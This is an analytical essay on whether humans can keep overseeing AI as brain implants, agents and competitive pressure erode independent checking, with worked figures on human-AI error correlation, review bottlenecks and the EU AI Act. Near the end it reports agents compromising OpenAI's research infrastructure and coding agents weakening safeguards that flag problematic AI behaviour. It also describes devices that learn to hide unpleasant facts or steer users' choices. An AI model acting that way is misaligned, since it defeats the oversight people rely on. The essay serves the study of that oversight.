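Researchers could test whether a sentence is the user's own. Nagarajan proposes keeping the decoded brain signal the same and changing only the assistance, for example by comparing the decoder alone, the decoder with completion, and a version that completes only when its confidence is high. Users would then rate how far each sentence was theirs and whether it preserved their meaning. Ideally, they would record their intended meaning before seeing the sentence, perhaps by choosing letters with their eyes, because a fluent sentence might change their memory of what they meant. Researchers could also slip in a few completions with the wrong meaning and measure how many the user rejects.

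### Neuroadaptive overfitting

A device that adapts to its user can get worse at serving her while it appears to improve. Nagarajan calls this neuroadaptive overfitting. It occurs when a device keeps adjusting its help in response to signals such as quick acceptance or low effort, and so improves short-term performance while damaging something the user cares about more. In symbols,

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

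where ΔP is the change in short-term performance and ΔG the change in a lasting goal that researchers specified in advance.

A speech device might learn from the completions its user accepts. When she is tired in the evenings, she accepts "I'm fine, thank you" even though her shoulder hurts, and the device starts to offer such phrases more often. Her measured speed rises and her effort falls, but her nurse hears less about the pain. Similarly, a rehabilitation robot that moves a stroke patient's arm for him could produce smoother exercises each week while he gets too little practice to recover the movement.

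Nagarajan attributes this failure mainly to what the machine has learned to aim for, unlike automation bias, where the main fault lies in how a person responds to a machine. She also excludes over-assistance, her term for when a device always helps too much but never changes. The concept is useful because it predicts that the usual measures of a BCI, such as speed, accuracy and ease of use, could all improve during the failure. The idea is still a hypothesis, since she presents no new data and cites no device that has failed in exactly this way.

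Her remedy is to vary the amount of help with the situation:

| Situation | What the device does |
|---|---|
| Clear signal, little at stake | Helps quickly, for example by completing a word or smoothing a movement |
| Moderate uncertainty | Offers ranked alternatives, shows its confidence or asks for a light confirmation |
| High uncertainty, or a serious risk if it is wrong | Asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing, or returns control to the user or a clinician |

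She doesn't want to slow everything down, because fast help reduces fatigue and some users may reasonably prefer speed to detailed control. But the device has to detect when it should slow down. If a language model wrongly assigns high confidence to "now" as the patient's meaning, a check that relies on that confidence will let the sentence through. It would be safer to base the decision on something other than the model's confidence, such as a rule that any sentence about medical treatment needs confirmation.

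Users also have to confirm a choice through the same link that made it uncertain. If a decoder is right 59% of the time, three identical answers in a row are right about 75% of the time (0.59³ / (0.59³ + 0.41³)). This assumes the errors are independent, which is unlikely when the readings come moments apart. In the kitchen study, users could also cancel a selected action by clenching their jaw before the robot began, and the device distinguished a clench from rest 96% of the time in tests. A person who can still move one muscle reliably may gain more control by using that muscle to cancel actions than by getting a better decoder.

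### Would implants let people keep pace with AI?

Musk wants implants to do much more than restore lost abilities. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay by the blogger Tim Urban, explains his reasoning. Musk divides the mind into an emotional layer, the limbic system, and a planning layer, the cortex. Phones and computers already add a digital "tertiary layer", but people communicate with it slowly, by typing or talking. With a fast enough connection, he argued, AI could become part of each person rather than a separate rival. In *The Merge*, Vance reports that Musk still expects humans and machines to merge. Investors take the idea seriously too. Merge Labs, a BCI company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised $252 million in January 2026.

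Musk's comparison of AI to another layer of the brain does include an example of a cleverer system serving a simpler one, since the cortex spends much of its time working out how to satisfy urges that come from the limbic system. But the cortex can't survive without the rest of the brain, whereas a company can run the same AI without connecting it to a brain. The AI therefore doesn't have the same reason to serve its user.

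A faster link also saves only the time people spend communicating. If someone needs t seconds to think about a decision and c seconds to express it, even an instantaneous link can speed her up by a factor of no more than

(t + c) / t = 1 + c/t

If someone spends two seconds thinking and four typing, a BCI can make them at most 3 times faster, because it can remove the typing time but not the thinking time. If AI doubled in speed every year, it would cancel that gain in about 19 months, and the BCI couldn't provide any more. For a paralysed person who thinks for the same two seconds but takes a minute to spell out an answer, the limit is 31 times faster. This explains why a BCI can transform that person's life yet do little to help someone with a keyboard keep up with AI.

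Supporters can reply that a link with enough bandwidth would speed up thinking as well as communication. The tertiary layer might recall facts, run calculations and suggest conclusions as quickly as the user's own memory does, and this gain would grow as AI improved. But the growth would come from the machine's thinking, so the combined system could keep up with AI without any improvement in the user's independent ability to check it.

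The user also slows the system down, and the easiest way to speed it up is to ask less of the user. In the kitchen study, full automation was almost three times as fast as shared autonomy because the robot needed the user's input for 17 seconds instead of 143. The brain signals were just as hard to read in both cases. Buterin hopes that implants will bring human feedback into every step, but a designer who wants speed has a reason to use them for only a few brief choices.

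People may be able to oversee a machine without matching its speed. A taxi passenger, for example, can stop a car whose engine turns over thousands of times a minute. A brain implant could help by delivering the user's stop signal sooner, if the user can recognise trouble without following every step the machine takes.

Military planners also have reasons to want faster links. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to develop non-surgical interfaces for healthy service members that would read from and write to the brain. Possible uses included controlling swarms of drones and defending computer networks. Such a link might help a pilot redirect several aircraft at once, but it would help much less with approving targets, because a careful officer spends most of her time on that task examining evidence.

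### When the machine can write to the brain

A device that writes to the brain raises a more serious problem, because it could affect the judgement the user needs to oversee it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a system able to read and respond to brain activity within milliseconds could steer someone's choices to benefit a third party without the person noticing. Suppose an implant that treats anxiety also helps its owner manage her money. If the stimulation calms her whenever a risky investment comes up, she may approve it because she feels no alarm, even though she has all the information and full authority to refuse.

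Nobody has shown that a current device can do this. Today's stimulation is crude compared with a choice as specific as a particular investment, and doctors use it to treat symptoms. But a device can influence its user without stimulating the brain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention headbands on sale now that record brain activity during sleep and respond with sound. Chen and colleagues describe NeuroChat, an AI tutor that estimates a student's engagement from her brain activity and adjusts the lesson to match. This may be good teaching, but an advertiser could use the same method to find out which message works on a user and show her more of it. A ban on stimulating the brain would therefore remove only the most direct route to influence. It would still help, because a user can look away from a screen more easily than she can ignore a change in her own mood.

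Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that the AI in brain–computer interfaces should have a doctor's or lawyer's duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and that a separate "guardian" model should help enforce them. They argue that the user can't observe how a device interprets her signals, so she needs protection that doesn't depend on her vigilance. A guardian model could catch some abuses, but the user couldn't see its mistakes any better than she could see the device's. The same company might also control both models.

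Researchers could provide a more independent check by asking a user to make the same kinds of decisions with stimulation on and off, without telling her which was which, and looking for systematic differences. Someone other than the user would have to run the test, preferably not the manufacturer. Soldiers might need this protection more than patients do, because they may be less free to refuse a device or switch it off, and a commander could want them to feel fewer doubts.

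### Better feedback about what people want

The best case for BCIs as a tool of oversight rests more on the information they could give a machine about its user than on their speed. A click on "approve" is the same whether the user agrees enthusiastically, agrees reluctantly or isn't paying attention, so developers who train AI on such clicks may reward the wrong behaviour. Brain activity might help to distinguish these states.

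When people see a mistake, their brains produce a recognisable electrical response within about half a second. In a modest precedent from 2017, researchers at MIT and Boston University used this signal to correct a robot's choices as it sorted objects, without the person pressing anything. An agent that paused whenever its user's brain registered a mistake could respond to doubts she hadn't yet put into words. A device might also detect that she had stopped paying attention and not count her approval as valid.

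But these signals depend on the user noticing a problem. If a dangerous command looks harmless to her, her brain won't register a mistake, and a more sensitive electrode won't help. A momentary reaction also differs from a considered judgement, since people may feel uneasy about a good decision or relaxed about a bad one. A machine trained to minimise signs of displeasure could learn to hide unpleasant facts, which would be another case of neuroadaptive overfitting. The signals would be more useful for deciding when to stop and ask the user than for guessing her answer.

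## Is the human check lost at some point between human and machine cognition?

The path Buterin describes, from drawing programs to brain implants and eventually to minds on computers, has no clear point where a person stops thinking and a machine takes over. An analyst could go far along it in small steps. She might let an AI sort her documents, then summarise them, then draft her conclusions, and then choose which questions to look into. Later, an implant might supply some of the memories and hunches she uses to judge the AI's drafts.

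### Two arguments about small steps

One can argue that moving gradually is safe:

1. After a small step, people are nearly the same as they were before it, so they can judge whether it was a mistake.
2. If it was, they can take it back.
3. So however many steps they take, they won't end up somewhere they would have refused to go.

One can also argue that moving gradually hides the loss:

1. No single step removes enough of a person's ability to check the machine for anyone to object to it.
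2. People compare each step with the one before, using judgement that earlier steps have already changed.
3. So they can lose the ability completely without ever coming to a step they had a reason to refuse.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the second pattern in software security. A company starts with AI that assists its programmers, then lets it write whole modules, then watch for attacks, and then test the software for weaknesses. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, but by the end AI models of the same kind are writing, defending and testing the code, with nobody outside to check them.

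In both arguments, the steps are small. The arguments differ over whether a person judges the twentieth step as well as she judged the first, and whether she can still go back. Someone who can undo one step may be unable to undo twenty. An analyst who has used summaries for a year can return to reading the documents themselves next week. After twenty years, her office may employ nobody who has ever read two hundred documents for one report, and competition may have made the slower method unaffordable.

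The human check could disappear even though nobody can name the step at which it does. People sometimes cite the lack of an identifiable step against the pessimistic argument, but a driver's eyesight can fail so slowly that no single month makes him unsafe, and he can still end up unable to see a pedestrian. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue similarly in *The extended mind* that whether a tool belongs to a person's mind may be indeterminate in some cases and still be clear in the central ones.

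Eyesight has no natural cutoff for safe driving, so governments set one. In Britain, a driver must be able to read a number plate from 20 metres. The choice of 20 metres is a little arbitrary, but the test works because the distance stays the same while the driver's eyesight gets worse. A test of whether people can still oversee AI would need an equally fixed standard.

### How a check can fail while the checker stays as accurate as before

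One candidate is the independence of the check, which the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's can measure. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a person who judges the same cases is wrong in 20%. Let p and q be the two error rates and r the correlation between the errors. The chance that both are wrong about the same case is

P(both wrong) = pq + r × √(p(1−p) × q(1−q))

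If the person rejects the AI's answer whenever she has judged the case correctly, an AI error gets through only when she is wrong too. The share of AI errors that get through is therefore P(both wrong) / p. With these error rates, pq is 1% and the square root is about 8.7%, which gives:

| Correlation between the errors (r) | Both wrong | AI errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20% |
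| 0.1 | 1.9% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 0.46 | 5.0% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.4 between human and AI errors is close to the highest these error rates allow, because the human and the AI can't both be wrong more often than the AI is. At that correlation, the human misses about nine in ten AI errors, compared with two in ten if the errors are unrelated.

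The person is wrong 20% of the time in every row, so a test of her accuracy would show no change. If the cases are yes-or-no questions, a rise in the correlation from 0 to 0.4 increases her agreement with the AI from 77% to 84% of cases. She also objects to fewer of the AI's correct answers, and her manager could easily mistake these changes for better teamwork.

The same example helps to settle the dispute about small steps. Suppose the correlation rises by 0.02 a year for twenty years, and her employer tests her every year on 100 of the AI's errors. She catches 80 at the start and 76 or 77 a year later. Two such tests typically differ by about five through chance alone, so if the employer compares each result only with the previous year's, no single drop looks worrying, even though she catches only ten after twenty years. If the employer compares each result with the first one instead,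 the fall becomes hard to attribute to chance after about four years, when she catches 66.

Small steps are therefore much safer if people keep measuring from where they started. That isn't easy, because the employer needs a way to recognise the AI's errors without relying on the AI, and people who begin work in year fifteen have no earlier result of their own to compare with.

Ghanem suggests a way to measure whether a reviewer's check is independent of the AI. The rate at which she misses the AI's own errors is divided by the rate at which she misses errors planted from another source. A ratio of 1 means the check is independent. If she misses 90% of the AI's errors but only 20% of the others, the ratio is 4.5.

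Few real checks would score exactly 1. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because some problems are hard for everyone. He expects a person's errors to be less correlated with an AI's than another AI's would be, but he doesn't take this for granted. He thinks people lose their independence with exposure to the machine, and that someone who reads its verdict before forming her own has already lost some.

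He also grants that an independent check doesn't have to be human. A proof checker doesn't share a language model's tendencies, but it can only compare a program with a specification, so it will pass a harmful program if the specification permits the harm. Ghanem therefore leaves people three jobs: deciding what the system should do, answering for it, and keeping the power to halt it.

### When a tool becomes part of the thinker

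The correlation is likely to rise as a person comes to trust a tool, and according to an influential theory, trust also helps make the tool part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that the mind can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

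Clark and Chalmers list four features that make this a clear case. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. He can easily get at its contents. When he reads an entry, he automatically endorses it. He wrote the entry because he had consciously accepted it, though they are less sure that this last feature is necessary.

This automatic endorsement is a problem for oversight. The notebook becomes part of Otto's mind partly because he doesn't check it. If he compared every address with a map before he set out, it would be more like a guidebook than a memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin whose notebook wrongly places the museum on 51st Street, and they conclude that the twin believes it is there. On their account, the error is the twin's own false belief rather than something outside him that misled him.

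The twin will discover his mistake when he reaches 51st Street and finds no museum, but an analyst who automatically endorses her AI's conclusion about a foreign government's intentions may never see such clear evidence if it is wrong.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that generative AI doesn't meet the conditions for being part of the mind because it is too capable to be endorsed automatically, so users have to adjust their trust to the case. This is good advice, but many people don't follow it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who consulted the AI mostly accepted its answers even when they were wrong. If the conditions depend on how a person actually treats a tool, a trusting user can meet the condition of automatic endorsement even though a careful user would not.

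Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, thinks designers should try to prevent this. Wheeler (2018) observes in *The reappearing tool* that skilled users stop noticing their tools, as a carpenter stops noticing the hammer. Designers often aim for this effect, and Clark, writing with Carter and Palermos, has argued that tools which extend the mind should "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers" of slow, conscious attention. Wheeler replies that this is dangerous when the tool itself classifies things. Researchers have made an image-recognition system misclassify photographs of cars by changing a few details too slightly for a person to see. Smart glasses might use a similar system to label the people their wearer meets. Some labels could be subtly wrong for months, and the wearer would treat those people accordingly without knowing that the glasses had influenced her.

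Naeem and Hauser (2024) argue in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* that a person can stop noticing a tool and still catch its failures. They imagine Saira, who is blind and wears an earpiece that names the objects in front of her. After a year, when it names a door, she no longer hears a voice and is simply aware of the door. One day in her own kitchen, the earpiece fails to mention the table. She knows the table is there, so she suddenly notices the earpiece. In the same way, a heart surgeon would stop if her AI recommended cutting an important vein, because she has been trained to treat that vein with great care.

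In both examples the person catches the error with knowledge that didn't come from the tool. Saira would be less safe in a stranger's kitchen, and a surgeon who had learned about veins from the same AI might cut. Naeem and Hauser accept much of this. They say people without expertise often can't detect a chatbot's errors, and they recommend that AI prone to subtle mistakes remain noticeable to its user. Their reply shows that trust and checking can coexist, at least while the user has another source of knowledge and the errors are obvious enough to conflict with it.

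Philosophers also disagree about whether a tool has to go unnoticed to count as part of the mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022) argue in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind* that it doesn't. If they are right, designers could make a tool noticeable and it could still be part of its user's mind. Oversight doesn't depend on the answer, because a person who accepts whatever her AI produces is a poor check on it whether or not it is part of her mind.

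A defender of close coupling could point out that people can't step outside their own memories to check them either, yet they manage, partly by comparing what they remember with what others remember. If Inga misremembers the address, a friend will probably remember it correctly, because their memories fail in different ways. But if she and her friends all rely on the same AI, they may all get the same wrong address.

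### Responding to human reasons

A machine may still act on a person's reasons even if it is part of her thinking. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for this. The paper is mainly about weapons, but it bases its account on a theory of when people control their own actions, and it cites Clark and Chalmers to support extending that theory to machines.

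Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so it would behave differently if either were different. They illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A long run of correct results under normal conditions is therefore weak evidence of tracking.

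The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands it and is in a position to answer for what it does. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who can't overrule an automatic system in an emergency may be responsible if he failed to check it before the flight. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes a passage in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a machine that responded perfectly to human reasons would still not be under meaningful human control if nobody understood and endorsed what it did.

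Their account is broader than human oversight in one respect, because the person in control doesn't have to be the user. The manufacturer's engineers might understand an implant well and answer for its behaviour while its wearer can't correct it at all. A wearer who hears that her implant is "under human control" should therefore ask who controls it. On their account, a system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

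Close coupling also makes it hard to observe whether a device tracks its user's reasons. If the device always does what she wants, it may be responding to her reasons, or it may have gradually changed them. If she wanted something else, the device would behave differently only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to change either what she wants or what the device does, and see whether the other changes too.

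Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply tracking to an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. They distinguish her immediate reasons, such as wanting to decline a particular meeting, from broader ones, such as keeping unpublished work confidential and staying on good terms with collaborators. The agent could follow every immediate instruction and still damage her relations with many people in her field. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and a later review of overall patterns might come too late.

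Baum and colleagues therefore want her to write down her rules, her values and when the agent should ask her, all before it starts. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises the instructions. This lets her reasons govern messages she never reads. But the revisions depend on what she notices in the records, and if the agent's messages have slowly changed her idea of a polite refusal, she will find nothing to revise.

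### Four tests

Four questions help show what a particular person has lost. Could she notice an error? Would she judge differently without the AI's help? Could she bear the consequences of stopping? Could she continue her work if the AI disappeared? The table gives rough answers for the analyst, the programmer who uses an agent, the paralysed user of an implant that moves a robotic arm, and a mostly artificial mind.

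| | Analyst | Agent's user | Implant user | Mostly artificial mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice an error? | Not if the summary leaves out the evidence | Some errors, if she looks in the right place | Usually, because she sees the arm move | Only with a part that doesn't share the fault |
| Judge differently unaided? | Probably, if she read the documents | Perhaps, if she read all the changes | No, she knows which cup she wants | There may be no unaided judgement left |
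| Stop at a bearable cost? | Yes, it costs her time | Usually, but some actions are irreversible | She can halt a movement, but giving up the device would cost her a lot | Perhaps only by becoming someone else |
| Carry on without the AI? | Yes, while she keeps the skill | Yes, if she can program, but more slowly | Not with this task | No |

The answers don't get steadily worse from left to right. The implant user depends on her machine far more than the analyst does on hers, but she is much more likely to notice when it goes wrong. Because people can lose these abilities in different orders, no single point between human and machine thinking marks the loss of the check. For oversight as a whole, though, the first and third questions matter most. The analyst can stop the process, but that doesn't make up for what her summary omits. Someone who notices every error but depends on the machine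 too much to stop it can only report the errors.

Giving up a device may be bearable at first but become harder over time. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) quote an epilepsy patient whose implant warned of likely seizures. The device seemed "like an alien at first", but later "it became me". It had given the patient confidence to cook and bathe safely. This appears to have been a great benefit, but it would also have made the device very hard to give up if its warnings had become unreliable.

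According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online AI services become vulnerable if those services are unavailable, for example in a power cut. It may be more dangerous if a company updates the model overnight and the service keeps running with different errors, because users are less likely to notice this than an outage, and those who can't work without the service have little choice but to accept the new version.

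The second question is hardest to answer for implants that affect thinking or mood. Lyreskog and colleagues describe a man with Parkinson's disease who became manic and reckless when doctors stimulated his brain, and was depressed and disabled when they switched the stimulation off. His unaided judgement was not obviously the better guide to what he wanted. A difference between aided and unaided judgement therefore shows that the device influences judgement, but not which judgement to trust.

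An implant's influence on a choice may also leave no visible sign. Lyreskog and colleagues point to evidence that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards. An implant that learned how its user justifies her choices could steer her towards ones she would find easy to justify. She would explain them fluently and sincerely, and it might be impossible to tell whether she would have chosen otherwise without the device. This is speculation about future implants. Switching a device on and off without telling the user, as in the blind tests of stimulation, could expose some of its influence. But this would work less well after many years, because the user's brain would still be adapted to the device when it was off.

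A mostly artificial mind could still check itself to some extent, since people already use one part of the mind to correct another. Naeem and Hauser describe someone who glimpses a lion on a dark city street and dismisses it because she knows that lions don't live there. Machine components could correct one another in the same way if their errors were unrelated, but components that came from one developer and learned from the same data might all make the same mistake. Even if such a check succeeded, it would be unclear whether to call it human, because the mind might have inherited its standards from a person, but no person outside it would be noticing the error.

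### Would the human part of a hybrid still matter?

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought merging with machines was pointless. He argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, making the result hardly different from a purely artificial mind. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discuss this argument in their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the same argument, although he favours connecting brains to computers. He thought enhancement would let people keep pace with advanced AI for only a couple of extra decades.

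If the brain and the machine contribute equally to a person's thinking at first and the machine's capacity doubles every year, the brain's share falls to about 0.1% after ten years. Kurzweil doesn't regard such an outcome as a disaster. *We Are the Borg*, in The American Scholar, reports his prediction that human thinking will be "largely nonbiological" by the late 2030s, but doubts that anyone knows enough about the brain to bring this about so soon.

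De Garis's conclusion does not follow just from the biological part's small share of the processing. Like the taxi passenger, a tiny biological part could direct a hybrid if the rest responded to its reasons and stopped when it objected. The small share still matters because a part that does 0.1% of the thinking can examine very little of the other 99.9%, so it will seldom have grounds to object.

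Sotala and Yampolskiy think the outcome depends on how people extend their brains. They consider it possible in principle to build an artificial extension with the same basic architecture as the brain and integrate it gradually. Someone who grew this way might stay roughly human and keep her original values. If people instead connected their brains to programs that work very differently, even modest differences might leave them with what another writer calls "cyborg values".

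The more closely the brain-like extension resembled the brain, the more likely it would be to make the same mistakes, and the correlation formula shows that this would make the two less able to correct each other. A program unlike the brain might be a better check on its user's errors but a greater danger to her values. A designer could try using brain-like components for goals and very different ones for checking facts, but nobody knows whether a mind can be divided that way.

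Competition could also remove the human check. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over their skills one by one to external modules that have no consciousness, until they no longer experienced anything. If modules that altered their users' values also gave them a large advantage, people who accepted them could outcompete those who refused. Each module might look like a reasonable purchase. This is the most extreme form of the pessimistic argument about small steps. A yearly test of how many errors someone catches wouldn't detect the change, because the hybrid of person and modules might be excellent at catching errors but no longer care about what the person had cared about.

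The researcher Carl Shulman raised a more practical objection to merging as a route to safe AI. A person who wants to link her brain to a very capable AI needs one that already does what people intend, in which case she doesn't need the link to make it safe. Otherwise, the link gives an unsafe machine access to the judgement she would use to detect the danger. The objection is strongest for AI far more capable than its user. It is weaker for an AI that is reliable at a narrow task, such as guiding an arm towards a cup, because the user can see for herself where the arm goes.

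## Do competition and law keep the human in place?

A person can check an AI only while some institution gives her the job and the time to do it. Careful review makes a company slower than a rival that skips it, and the gap widens as AI gets faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the same problem in computers in 1967. When engineers speed up one part of a job, the part that stays slow takes up more and more of the total time. If human review takes a share h of the original time and the rest of the work becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives

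overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose review takes 10% of the time and AI makes everything else 20 times faster. The whole job then speeds up 1 / (0.10 + 0.045), or about 6.9 times. It can never speed up more than 10 times, because the review alone still takes a tenth of the original time. A rival who drops the review has no such limit:

| How much faster AI makes the other work | Speed-up with review | Share of time spent on review | Speed-up without review |
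|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 5 times | 3.6 | 36% | 5.6 |
| 20 times | 6.9 | 69% | 22 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 92% | 111 |

The reviewers do the same amount of work in every row. In the first row they cause a minor delay, and in the last the company spends nearly all its time waiting for them.

The rival's advantage is smaller if other steps also stay slow. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, point out that speeding up some scientific tasks may do little for science as a whole while other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. If laboratory work that AI can't speed up takes another 20% of the time, a company that keeps its reviewers can become at most 3.3 times faster, and its rival at most 5 times. If the work divides easily, a company can also have several people review different parts at once.

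Skipping review can also waste time. If a 100-day project includes ten days of review and the other work becomes 20 times faster, the project takes 14.5 days with review and 4.5 without. Review therefore saves time if it prevents mistakes that would take more than ten days to fix. This calculation covers only mistakes that the company has to fix. If the mistakes hurt other people, a company that skips review loses nothing by making them unless customers, courts or regulators make it pay.

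### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and economies have served people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions could not run without human work and cooperation.
2. As AI does more of that work better or more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to rely on people less.
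3. An institution that doesn't need people has less reason to serve them, and they have less power to make it do so.
4. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to resist. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on influencing the laws that govern it.
5. People could therefore permanently lose nearly all influence over their future, even if no AI ever seized power and nobody intended the result.

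A government that relies on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble one that relies on oil, with less need for educated workers or contented taxpayers. Rulers also depend on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons could remove that risk.

One reply is that people can keep power even when their work isn't needed. Pensioners vote and own property, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. These examples show that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But they don't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone, because pensioners live among people who still work, and Norway still needed teachers, police and soldiers after it found oil.

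Another reply is that if AI systems reliably do what their users want, people can ask their own systems to warn them and defend their interests. This would mostly help those who control capable systems. An AI could serve a company's managers perfectly while the company did less and less for everyone else.

Governments could also impose the same rules on all competitors, as they do with limits on lorry drivers' working hours. A shared rule removes the advantage of dropping the human, at least within one country. Rival states find such rules harder to agree on, especially for work such as military targeting. Only the second of the five steps has much direct evidence so far, and the last is a forecast.

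People who work closely with AI may stay in their jobs longer than colleagues who don't use it, because they get more done. But the institution also learns from them how to do the work without them. Working closely with AI might help an analyst keep her ability to notice errors, though it can't make her employer need her. A clerk whose signature the law requires can halt an office by refusing to sign, even if she is much worse at finding mistakes than an expert the office can ignore.

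### AI companies as a test case

AI companies face strong competition and have the most capable agents, so they should be among the first to drop people from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

| Time a person would need for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
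|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, which could explain part of the rise. Success also depended heavily on the task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

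A rough calculation shows how much pressure these success rates create to skip review. Suppose a researcher delegates only tasks of two to four hours, spends no time on those that succeed, and does the rest herself at her old speed. At a 46% success rate, she finishes the tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (1 / 0.54). If she also spends a tenth of the original time checking results, she is only 1.6 times as fast. At a 95% success rate, she would be 20 times as fast without checking and 6.7 times as fast with it. For now, the agents' failures slow her down more than checking does, but that will reverse if the agents keep improving.

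The researchers already have more agent work than they could follow closely. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour an agent worked. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak.

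People still supply much of the judgement. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's position that "humans are still central to AI development". Humans can be central to choosing research questions even if few people read the code.

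Other developers report a similar shift. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. In one case, it diagnosed a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could refuse, but her ability to spot a bad repair would depend on how much of the work she looked at.

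Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, expects people to keep an important role in AI research for roughly two more years. In an interview reported by Xu Chao for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he says researchers now supply insights and direction while agents simplify execution. He compares researchers' future role with that of humans in chess. Tworek has since founded a company that aims to automate AI research, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast.

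People at OpenAI have also used their power to halt training. On 20 July 2026 the company shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Two weeks is a long delay in such a competitive industry, so the pause is evidence that competition doesn't always keep a company from stopping, though it came only after the agents had done the damage. In October OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, which is a more direct threat to the people who rely on those flags.

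OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A mandatory rule would let a company slow down without falling behind its competitors, because the rule would bind them too.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that help to decide who gets a job, a loan, welfare benefits or asylum. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary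 competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency it calls automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice still misled them. A warning in the provider's manual would protect overseers even less than such a course.

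The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would confirm 20% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, both would confirm only 4%. If both defer to the same confidence score, the figure could approach 20%. EU or national law can waive the rule in policing, border control, migration and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can cause someone to lose their freedom.

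These requirements don't yet apply to most high-risk systems. For uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. The European Commission also presented the wider package as a way to make European companies more competitive, so the pressure to move faster can affect the law as well as the companies.

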